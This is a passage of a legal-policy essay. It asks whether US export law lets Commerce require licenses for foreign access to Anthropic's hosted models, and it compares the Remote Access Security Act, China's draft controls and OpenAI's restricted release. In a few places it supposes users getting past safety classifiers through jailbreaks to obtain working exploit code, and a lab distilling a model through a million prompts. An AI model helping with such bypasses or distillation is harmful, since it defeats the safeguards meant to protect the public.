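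However, officials would have to link each kind of answer to a covered item. The information must be "necessary" for that item in the regulations as Rozenshtein quotes them, and "required" in Mayer Brown's reading. Under either wording, a merely helpful answer isn't enough. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

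The exclusion for published information also applies to a model's output, so a textbook explanation of a well-known flaw is not controlled when a model repeats it. The exclusion does not cover a working attack on a flaw that nobody has reported, because no publication contains it.

Anthropic might also deny that it is the exporter. In 2009, BIS decided that a cloud provider does not export the data its customers generate, because the customers get the main benefit. But those customers were running programs on rented machines. Anthropic's model writes the answer and its servers send it, so Anthropic would probably bear more responsibility than a company that rents out computers.

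The more serious difficulty is that Lutnick's June 12 letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers. Harvard Law Review objects that answers which do not exist yet are at most something a user could obtain. In Rozenshtein's view, Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagree about whether they could. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned about offensive capabilities and was not claiming power over AI models in general. That fits the officials' concerns better than the letter's wording.

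### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill on this subject, the *Remote Access Security Act*, when Lutnick sent the letter. The version the House passed defines "remote access" as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction from a different location than the item's. The definition covers such access only if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would add remote access to ECRA alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, letting Commerce require licenses for it and punish violations. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval.

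The definition applies to any foreign person, although Michael Baumgartner, one of the bill's cosponsors, told the House that it covered people from countries of concern such as China and Russia. It depends on where the item is, not on which country the user is in, so a Canadian in Seattle using a server in Virginia would be covered.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* tracks a companion bill from Senator David McCormick, which had gone to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows that the House bill went to the same committee and was still there in August. It is not law, so Commerce could not have relied on it in June.

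Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it used. If "export" already included remote access, Congress would have little reason to add it as a separate category. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in the debate that govinfo reproduces that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The June 12 letter did not change everyone's mind. Two weeks later, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a separate Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying that adversaries were still "simply renting what they can't buy".

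But legislators pass bills to clarify powers as well as to create them. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law does not "explicitly cover" remote access. Congress might want to settle a dispute about existing authority, or to attach penalties and reporting duties to it. Amo also said that the Biden administration's 2025 rule took steps against remote access to chips, which suggests that BIS believed it could take some action under the existing statute. And a bill that has passed only one chamber is weak evidence of what a different Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018.

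Another reason not to read too much into the bill is that most of the House debate was about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centers. A company that rents a chip runs its own program on it and may receive no American know-how, but it might receive some from a hosted model. A legislator could therefore consistently believe that renting out chips is not an export and that providing some of a model's answers is.

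The bill can be read as only clarifying existing law, but Amo himself described it as giving BIS "statutory authority", and its drafters left the definition of export unchanged and added remote access alongside it. This is moderate evidence against Commerce's reading of the law. BIS's 2014 and 2016 statements are stronger evidence, because BIS was interpreting its own regulations and companies acted on its interpretation.

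### Six cases

Suppose Anthropic copies the weights of Fable 5 to a server in Toronto. That is an export to Canada even if only Americans work there, because the rule on shipments doesn't depend on who receives the item. Section 734.18 makes an exception for unclassified files that the sender encrypts end to end to a set standard and does not store in certain countries, including China and Russia but not Canada. An encrypted backup in Toronto could qualify, but decrypting the weights there to run the model would raise the question of a license again. A provider that serves Canadian customers from a Canadian data center therefore has to export the weights, even if it never gives them to a customer.

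A French engineer in San Francisco who works directly with the weights is a harder case. She might not be a foreign person, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page exempts permanent residents and people with protected status. If she is on a temporary visa, the answer depends on whether weights are technology or more like object code. If they are technology, Anthropic makes a deemed export to France when she inspects or copies them in a way that reveals the technology. If she has a password but never uses it, she has only potential access. The 2011 opinion wouldn't help Anthropic, because the technology belongs to the company and not to a customer whose data she sees.

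When a user in Paris asks Fable 5 for a fish soup recipe, Anthropic transmits the answer out of the United States, but a recipe doesn't need a license on any ordinary reading of the rules. Even if it counted as information for producing a commodity, it would be uncontrolled technology, and probably published as well. If access is the export, however, the content of the answer doesn't matter. The June 12 letter then made it unlawful to give the user access to Fable 5 without a license, whether the user wanted a soup recipe or a cyberweapon.

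The same user then asks for code that exploits a flaw in a bank's software. If a classifier stops the request, there is no dangerous answer to export. If the user gets past the classifier and receives working code for an unreported flaw, Commerce's case is strongest, because the model has sent something new and potentially controlled to a foreign country. Commerce would still have to identify the covered item and show that sending such information to France requires a license. The Ohio manufacturer could ship its lathe to Germany without one, and some controlled technology can also go to friendly countries without a license. The user's reasons might matter too, since a bank's own security team could request the same code to test its defenses.

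Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen sends Anthropic's model a million prompts through hundreds of accounts to train a rival model. Each answer may be harmless on its own, so reviewing the answers one at a time would miss the purpose of the campaign. The strongest argument that this is an export is that the campaign as a whole is an inspection that reveals technology, and that the laboratory causes the release. Anthropic would face much greater legal risk if it recognized the pattern and kept selling access. BIS has not said how many answers would amount to an export or how closely the copy would have to match the original, and neither threshold follows from the existing definitions.

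Openly published weights are not subject to the EAR. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it along, and posting it on a public website is enough. Anyone abroad, including in China, may then download it without an export license. BIS made exceptions to this rule for certain encryption software and for files that machines can use to make guns, but not for model weights. When a commenter on the draft of the 2016 rule called internet posting a loophole, BIS confirmed that published technology is outside the EAR. It conceded that its definition did not address material posted by someone other than the rightful owner, so the status of stolen weights is less clear.

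Harvard Law Review says the exception, which it describes as covering widely disseminated software, offers Anthropic a "plausible out". That seems optimistic. Section 734.7 does list subscriptions open to anyone as a way of publishing, but Fable 5's subscribers could buy only answers and could not get the model or pass it along. Mythos 5 was never on public sale. Still, if Commerce insists that using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, the model looks more like something Anthropic had already made available to the public. On a literal reading of section 734.7, Anthropic could also have taken Fable 5 outside the EAR by posting the weights online for everyone, including the military intelligence services that Lutnick cited.

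## Three ways to impose a license requirement

Most exports need no license, so even if Fable 5's answers are exports, Commerce still needed a legal power to require a license for these two models. BIS could add an entry for such models to the public control list. Commerce could control them as an emerging technology under section 4817 of ECRA. Or BIS could tell Anthropic privately that it needed a license, in an "is informed" letter under section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Lutnick sent a letter that cited both section 4817 and section 744.22(b), and he did not use the list.

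| | Control list entry | Emerging technology (section 4817) | "Is informed" letter (section 744.22(b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS, normally after clearing a draft with other departments | Several departments identify the technology, then Commerce controls it | BIS |
| What officials must find | That the control serves the purposes Congress set in ECRA | That the technology is essential to national security | An unacceptable risk of use by or for the military intelligence of certain countries |
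| Who else has a say | Other departments, and the public, often only after the rule takes effect | Defense, Energy, State and others, and the public through a comment period | Nobody, as far as the section requires |
| What becomes public | The entry, its technical limits and BIS's explanation | The technology under consideration, though an interim control can be private | Nothing, unless BIS chooses to publish |
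| Speed | Usually months to draft, but it can bind on the day of publication | Months or years to identify the technology, after which a control can bind at once | The same day |

### An entry on the control list

A control list entry applies to every company that has the item. BIS describes the item in technical terms, so a company can work out for itself whether it needs a license, as the lathe manufacturer did from its machine's accuracy and size.

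BIS had already written an entry for AI models, 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. As an interim final rule, it took effect before BIS had considered public comments, on January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Much of it concerned advanced chips, but 4E091 covered the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private.

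*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the threshold as 10^26 training operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Leading models of 2026, such as Fable 5, very probably exceeded it.

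The entry excluded models below the threshold and, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, models whose weights are freely available to the public. BIS required a license for all destinations and would normally have refused one, but Wiley lists 18 foreign destinations, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, for which BIS would normally have granted one. The June 12 order did not distinguish between allies and rivals.

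BIS also tried to close some loopholes in the entry. It extended the control to certain weights produced abroad with American technology. It also warned American cloud companies to watch for customers that are US subsidiaries of foreign firms, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains. Such a subsidiary could have a model trained in Virginia and then send the weights to its parent.

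BIS classed the weights as technology, so an American laboratory that let a foreign employee inspect them in Seattle would by default be making a deemed export. Unless BIS exempted such releases, the laboratory would need a license for the employee's home country. BIS would presume approval if the employee were French and denial if the employee were Indian.

The entry was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although BIS was not enforcing it. The Harvard Law Review treats the AI Diffusion Rule as rescinded in May 2025, but BIS only announced the rescission then. BIS removed the text in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule published on November 19, 2026, in which it also wrote that the older rule had "never been enforced".

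If Commerce had started enforcing 4E091 in June, Anthropic and its competitors would have faced the same published threshold, but this would not have done what officials wanted. The entry covered weights, which foreign customers of Fable 5 never receive. It also did not depend on a model's safeguards or on whether anyone had found a jailbreak, so it would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike because they share an underlying model.

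A rule can take effect immediately and still come with public reasons. BIS made its November 2026 rule effective on publication and gave the public 60 days to comment afterward. The rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS named the dangers it had in mind, including cyber-espionage and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The usual objection to the list, that it is slow, is partly right because officials need time to decide which items to cover and to describe them precisely enough. On June 12 officials had known about the Amazon researchers' findings for about a day, and it is hard to see how they could have turned those findings into a technical description that covered the right models and no others.

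For such cases, BIS can act faster by using the temporary category 0Y521. A letter for the kind of item replaces the Y, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. BIS can use the category for an item not yet on the list if it gives a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. The Defense and State Departments have to agree. A listing lasts a year unless BIS extends it or gives the item a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyze geospatial images, and required a license to export it anywhere except Canada.

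Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it, so that all developers would know the thresholds. This seems the best list option for responding to a sudden discovery. BIS could describe a capability, such as writing working attacks on unreported flaws, and take a year to refine the description. It would still need a test that separates the models it wants to control from the rest. Because a 0Y521 listing covers an item, Commerce would also have to show that providing hosted access counts as exporting that item.

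### Emerging technologies under section 4817

Congress wrote section 4817 for technologies too new to be on the control list. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, the section replaced a plan to widen government review of American companies' investments, including some that might pass uncontrolled technology to foreigners. Congress chose instead to address that risk through an export control process that involves several agencies and allows public comment.

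Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President must first establish a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify these technologies. The process includes Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and other agencies as appropriate. To qualify, a technology must be essential to national security and not already belong to certain other categories of critical technology. The agencies draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments, and advice from Commerce's expert committees. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also include a notice and comment period.

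"Essential to national security" is a broad phrase. In a 2018 notice, which EMSNow reproduces, Commerce suggested that it could cover, for example, technologies with possible uses in conventional weapons, intelligence collection, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, and those that could give the United States a military or intelligence advantage. The notice also listed artificial intelligence among the fields to consider. A model that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly any human expert could plausibly meet this test. But Commerce was only asking for comments, and the notice made no finding about any particular model.

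After a technology has been identified, Commerce controls it under subsection (b)(1), the provision that Lutnick cited. According to the text on LegalFix, Commerce may publish regulations or use interim controls, such as telling a company that its export needs a license. Congress therefore expected Commerce to send letters to individual companies, and the dispute is over what has to happen before Commerce can send one.

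Subsection (b)(1) applies to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". On the straightforward reading, the agencies must first identify the technology, with public notice and comment, and an interim control only lets Commerce act before it finishes a regulation. Four House members asked Lutnick on June 18 whether his department had completed the interagency and public steps before identifying the two models and, if not, what allowed it to skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

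Commerce could answer that an interim power is of little use if the government must first announce its concern and wait for comments, because a foreign intelligence service could use the model in the meantime. Commerce might add that the statute requires the process to include a comment period but does not require that period to end before the first control. On this view, officials could provisionally identify a dangerous model, impose a control that night and take public comments afterward, much as BIS does with interim final rules.

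That argument about the timing of public comments is reasonable, but several agencies still have to identify the technology. Interim controls would be useful even with that requirement, because writing a regulation can take months after officials have identified a technology, and a letter can cover that gap. The head of BIS told Congress that the decision had no interagency review, so section 4817 looks like a weak basis for the order unless Commerce can point to an earlier identification that covered these models.

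Parts of the section suggest that Congress was thinking more about transfers of know-how than about ordinary sales. For example, Commerce doesn't have to require a license when an American company sells a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers, along with the technology that goes with it. This exception might well apply to Fable 5, which was on general sale, but it doesn't stop Commerce from requiring a license anyway.

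A private letter under section 4817 should not stay hidden from Congress for long either, because Commerce must report to eight committees, four in each chamber, at least every 180 days on what it has done under the section. That gives Congress some oversight, though a report would have come too late to affect an order that lasted 18 days.

BIS can also control emerging technologies by publishing a rule. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security* reports one that put worldwide controls on quantum computing items and some advanced chipmaking technology. A worldwide requirement is therefore not unusual in itself, but imposing one by letter on a single company's product, as happened in June, was new.

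### What an "is informed" letter does

The general rule in BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires a company to get a license if it *knows* that an item is going to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries. A company selling to an apparently ordinary buyer usually has no such knowledge. The government might have it, perhaps from an intercepted message or an informant. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell the company that it needs a license because of an "unacceptable risk", regardless of what the company knows.

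This instrument makes sense when the danger is a particular buyer. A public rule would warn the buyer, who could then set up a new front company. It would also burden every other exporter because of one suspicious sale. BIS can also act before the shipment leaves, which matters because nobody can reliably recover an item from a foreign intelligence service.

But paragraph (b) does not require secrecy. BIS may notify a company individually, amend the EAR, or publish a separate notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS could therefore have made the June 12 requirement public and applied it to other developers with similar models.

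The paragraph contains few procedural safeguards. It doesn't require consultation with other departments, a written explanation or a particular official's signature, and it sets no time limit. BIS has included more safeguards in some similar clauses. For example, the clause on certain cameras in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets only a named senior official make the decision and requires written notice within two working days of oral notice. Neither safeguard would have changed much in June, when a cabinet secretary signed a letter within hours of the calls.

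BIS must still find a risk involving military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or two groups of countries under embargo or terrorism-related controls. The section defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard, and its named examples include services in Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department also qualify. China's Ministry of State Security does not, because it is a civilian agency, and criminal hackers do not unless they work for a military service. The section refers exporters to section 744.21 for other government intelligence organizations in these countries, and BIS has a similar power to send letters under that section.

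A military-intelligence end *use* is defined narrowly as developing, producing, operating or maintaining military items that support one of these services, or building something into those items. Using a model to break into a bank doesn't obviously count. But paragraph (b) also covers items destined for a military-intelligence end *user*, so Commerce could rely on the risk that the GRU would use Fable 5 for any purpose.

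The House members also asked whether other public models, including open ones, had the same capability. If they did, stopping Fable 5 would reduce the risk much less, and BIS would have trouble explaining why only this model posed an unacceptable risk.

### Can section 744.22 support a worldwide order?

Commerce's textual argument for requiring licenses on exports to unlisted countries is stronger than the list of countries suggests. Under paragraph (b), the risk must come from a listed country's intelligence service, but the export can go anywhere. The section covers the listed countries' military-intelligence users "wherever located", and diverted items normally pass through a harmless destination first. If a Russian military-intelligence (GRU) officer is likely to use an account in Toronto, a license requirement only for exports to Russia would not cover that account.

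This argument is stronger for hosted access than for a physical good such as a lathe. A lathe has to be shipped to its final user, and customs officers or shipping records may reveal the route. With hosted access, an intelligence officer can open an account under a false name from anywhere, or borrow one from a company in an allied country. Officials also had a specific case in mind, the South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China.

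BIS has written narrower clauses than section 744.22(b) when it wanted them. A 2001 version of the nuclear controls let BXA (as BIS was then called) require a license only for specified items going to "specified end-users". The camera clause has the same limit. Section 744.22(b) refers to "specific exports" and doesn't require BIS to specify the recipient. Commerce could argue that all exports of two named models count as "specific exports".

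The opposing argument also starts from the words "specific exports". A requirement that covers every foreign person, for any purpose, is hard to describe as one for specific exports. BIS must also require the license *because of* the unacceptable risk, so there ought to be some connection between the risk and the exports it restricts. That connection is plausible for an anonymous account opened abroad, but much weaker for a British government laboratory or for a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic employs and supervises in its own offices. If the possibility that someone might pass an item on were enough, BIS could use the section to control almost any useful product everywhere, and the list of countries would have almost no effect.

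The licensing procedure is also a poor fit for a worldwide order, since BIS seems to have written the section with suspect transactions in mind. An applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user of the item. An applicant selling to a hospital in Oslo would have nothing to report. BIS also reviews every application under the section with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a sale to the GRU but would also make refusal the likely outcome for the hospital sale.

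BIS took a more selective approach to diversion in its November 2026 chip rule. It found an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and added a license requirement for those five countries, but exempted companies with American headquarters or parents as long as they meet reporting requirements. Chips are easier to track than online accounts, so BIS might reasonably need a broader rule for a hosted model. Still, the chip rule suggests that Commerce could have exempted some low-risk groups on June 12, such as Anthropic's own staff and allied governments.

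Commerce's best case probably combines the two powers cited in the letter. Section 744.22(b) provides for a risk finding and a procedure for notifying a single company. Section 4817 requires Commerce to consider existing country restrictions and likely users, but doesn't limit controls to particular destinations. If Commerce had properly identified these models under section 4817, the worldwide scope would be much easier to defend. Without that identification, the scope has to rest on section 744.22 alone. That section reasonably supports restricting foreign accounts that could hide a listed service, but gives little support for cutting off everyone else.

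### China's Announcement No. 48

China took a more public approach four months later. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue and gave the public until November 15 to comment. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, lists 23 AI technologies, grouped under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

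China's export catalogue has two parts, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains. One lists technologies that companies may not export, and the other lists restricted technologies, which need approval under separate rules. The draft would restrict AI models with 2 trillion parameters or more, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that a model's ranking also matters.

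The number of parameters is easier to check than the training computation in 4E091, because anyone with the weights can count them. But it is a cruder measure of ability, since a smaller model trained on more or better data can outperform a larger one. Beijing's draft therefore also lists some dangerous capabilities directly. It would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. These capabilities are close to the Mythos 5 abilities that worried American officials.

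China would treat open models leniently. MOFCOM excludes technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open model in the world. Its size puts it above the threshold, but its weights are already public. Its developer could release a successor under an automatic license, which MOFCOM says would be issued almost immediately.

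The new catalogue entries were only a proposal, but a registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, an exporter must register on MOFCOM's website before exporting any of the listed technologies. The duty also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The exporter has to name the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. The announcement doesn't make registration depend on MOFCOM's approval.

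China's ministry also kept some discretion. It can require registration in other situations by sending a notice, similar to an "is informed" letter. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, and the ministry's published reasons are general. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson warned of attacks on critical infrastructure and defense systems but cited no particular incident or test. Companies still learned far more about what the government wanted to control, and why, than Anthropic's competitors could learn from Lutnick's private letter.

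The spokesperson also answered the question that American law leaves open, saying that an export occurs when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A bank in Toronto would therefore need the model to be exported if it wanted to install a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, but not if its engineers only sent prompts to that model through an API, a website or an app.

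## How licensed access to a hosted model would work

Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic could lawfully keep serving foreign persons only if it got a license. Commerce later reopened access by sending more letters, so any account of how a licensed chatbot would work is partly guesswork, based on rules that BIS wrote for goods, software and technical data.

### Applying

The provider would apply through SNAP-R, BIS's online system, and the time limits from the lathe example would apply. Energy and State reviewed the lathe application, but Defense and State would more likely review one for a model that officials fear will help foreign military intelligence.

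Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the chair of an interagency committee decides within 14 days if the departments disagree. A department that still objects can appeal to two higher bodies, which have 11 days each, and then to the President. A fully contested application takes 90 days, including nine for BIS, 30 for the departments and five for each appeal. By comparison, the June 12 order lasted 18 days. BIS can also approve an application as an emergency, but that license expires by the end of the following month.

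Imposing the requirement was much quicker, because an "is informed" letter doesn't need sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to this at the July hearing that S&P Global covered. A provider can therefore lose its foreign users in an afternoon, and to get them back it has to satisfy several departments and overcome the presumption of denial in section 744.22.

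### What one license could cover

Like the lathe license, a license for a model would cover only the parties described in the application, and adding a party would generally require a replacement license. Listing each party by name works for a machine shop in Thailand but can't work for a product that signs up new users every minute.

Companies are easier to license because each one counts as a single party. A license to release technology to a company also covers foreign persons who are permanent, regular employees at the approved sites, except those from countries BIS excludes. If Commerce treats hosted access as a release of technology, a license for a bank in Oslo would cover the bank's Indian and Swedish staff, though probably not its freelancers.

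The regulation leaves some room for one license to cover a class such as "all consumers in Norway", because it refers to parties "described" in the application. BIS wouldn't have to cap the number of prompts, since it sets quantity limits only for physical goods. But it is also supposed to consider the reliability of each party, and it can't do that for people who haven't signed up yet. Exempting a class from the license requirement seems a better fit. Commerce did roughly this on June 26 for a group of "trusted partners", but did not disclose their number or its selection criteria, according to GovCon Wire.

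In a license for a hosted model, BIS might require the provider to keep certain classifiers running, log foreign use, report new jailbreaks within a day and forbid resale. The provider would have to pass the relevant conditions on to its customers in writing.

A license normally lasts four years, far longer than a leading model stays current, and a retrained successor might count as a new item. A license is also void from the day BIS issued it if the provider obtained it through a false or misleading statement. If a provider told BIS that its classifiers reliably block working exploits while it knew of a jailbreak, all the foreign use under that license could have been unlicensed.

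### Telling foreign persons from US persons

Without a license that covers all its users, the provider has to sort them by legal status, which is harder to establish than nationality. A Mexican citizen with a green card would keep access, while an Indian engineer who has spent ten years in Ohio on work visas would lose it.

Payment cards and location checks wouldn't reliably identify a Canadian living in Seattle. *The Off Switch*, a post by a lawyer at Chamberlain Hrdlicka, argues that Anthropic had to cut everyone off because, for privacy reasons, it did not collect users' nationality. (The post also wrongly states that there was no written order.) Having that data would have helped a little, but users could have lied about their nationality, and a nationality field would have misclassified green card holders.

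Identity documents are more reliable. A US passport proves citizenship, and a green card proves permanent residence. But many Americans have no passport, and an ordinary driver's license generally proves neither status. A provider holding scans of millions of passports would also be an attractive target for the intelligence services it was trying to keep out.

Some users never deal with the provider directly. Cloud companies resell access to models, and software firms build models into their own products, so the provider may know only those companies. Greenberg Traurig warns that compliance could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that routes prompts to a controlled model. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company might use a controlled model without choosing to.

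Software agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, make this worse. Suppose an insurer in Chicago runs an agent that sends claims to Fable 5 overnight and saves the summaries in a shared folder. The account belongs to an American company and the prompts come from a server in Illinois, but claims handlers in Manila read the results, which only the insurer can know. The provider could make the insurer promise to keep foreign persons out of the folder, but it would have to rely on the insurer to keep that promise.

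### A small error among 100 million accounts

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the maximum fine. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 30 million belong to foreign persons without a license. Its screening correctly blocks 99.5% of them, which would be very good for a check that people complete online in a few minutes. The other 0.5% get through:

30,000,000 × 0.005 = 150,000 unlicensed users.

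Screening also wrongly rejects some US persons, who need no license. If it rejects 2% of the 70 million US persons, it locks out 1.4 million people. The provider can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. To keep the number of unlicensed foreign users below 100, screening would have to miss fewer than one foreign person in 300,000.

Because a civil fine doesn't require willfulness, the provider could be liable for all 150,000 people, including those who fooled it with forged documents. At $374,474 per violation, the maximum fine would be about $56 billion if each person counted as one violation. If each person had 20 sessions and BIS counted every session as a violation, the maximum would be over $1.1 trillion.

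BIS would almost certainly not ask for anything close to that from a company that had screened carefully. But the provider would depend on officials' goodwill, which is uncomfortable for a company already in a dispute with them. Shutting the model down for everyone would avoid that risk.

Most of the 150,000 would be harmless people who got through the screening by accident. But the screening would work worst against the users Lutnick's letter was about, because a military intelligence service can supply good forgeries and recruit Americans to open accounts.

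BIS could remove much of the provider's liability by issuing a license that specifies the checks and authorizes access for anyone who passes them. The provider would then break the law only if it skipped a check, but officials would have to accept in advance that some foreign persons will pass the checks and gain access.

### Foreign employees

A provider's own foreign staff are a smaller, more sensitive group. Some handle weights and source code, where the legal case for a deemed export is stronger than for a customer's chat. Others, in sales or accounting, may use the model only as a customer would. Licensing the two groups separately would make sense.

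An American employer can identify employees who are not US persons without much difficulty. It already checks documents showing that new employees may work in the country, controls the computers its staff use, and can record who opens which files.

Licensing access for Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco is harder. The rule that extends a license to a recipient company's regular employees doesn't seem to help, because Anthropic needs no license to hold its own technology, so there is no license to cover them. Anthropic would presumably have to apply for each person separately, and the answer would depend on that person's home country. A research team with members from eight countries might get eight different answers on different days.

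A license could carry conditions like those in BIS's rules on satellite launches, which require the exporter to get the Defense Department's approval for a plan to control the transfer of technology and to arrange for the department to monitor its activities. A similar plan for an AI company might let foreign engineers run experiments on the weights inside a secure system but not copy the weights out of it. Officials would have good reason to decide these applications first, since the people waiting for approval might include those who repair the safeguards.

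### Approved users before launch

If the provider in the example served only 200 organizations of 500 people each, the same invented rates would give 150 unlicensed users instead of 150,000. If the permission also covered the organizations' foreign employees, the provider would not need to know anyone's immigration status, only who works at each organization, which the employer can tell it.

President Trump had already ordered officials to design a similar arrangement. His executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which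 a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Just Security points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though many people took them to be a wait before public release. It also notes that the order doesn't say when, or whether, the public gets the model. A developer and the government could agree to keep it among those partners indefinitely.

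At the time, the order looked mild. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* noted that most major developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified possible gaps if big developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

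The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later Commerce imposed a license requirement on Anthropic, which the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls a "stark contradiction". But the disclaimer applies only to what that section of the order authorizes, and a later section preserves agencies' legal powers. Lutnick claimed a power under ECRA, so his letter may have gone against the spirit of the order without breaching its terms.

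### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was the first company to go through a version of this process, before the framework existed. It had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

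On June 26 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on who chose them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each one, which OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean no more than sending a list. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others.

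CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The official was legally right, since OpenAI had received no order and faced no penalty. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI itself described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Commerce had taken a competitor's models offline. The best evidence that this mattered is Kessler's answer in July to a congressman who asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler said laboratories had now learned that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the process in the order.

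OpenAI got its model out in 13 days, much faster than a contested license application would have been, but it gave up some protection. A refused license applicant learns the legal basis and can appeal, while the June 2 order expressly creates no right that a company can enforce against the government.

### The framework since August

The White House finished the framework by its early August deadline and showed it to selected companies. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires the hacking benchmark to be classified but leaves the White House free to publish the rest. Nvidia took part in the meetings. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most open-source developers did not get a preview, and that by September a coalition from the left and right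 was asking for the framework to be published. Large companies could plan a launch around the rules, while smaller ones had to guess whether the rules applied to them.

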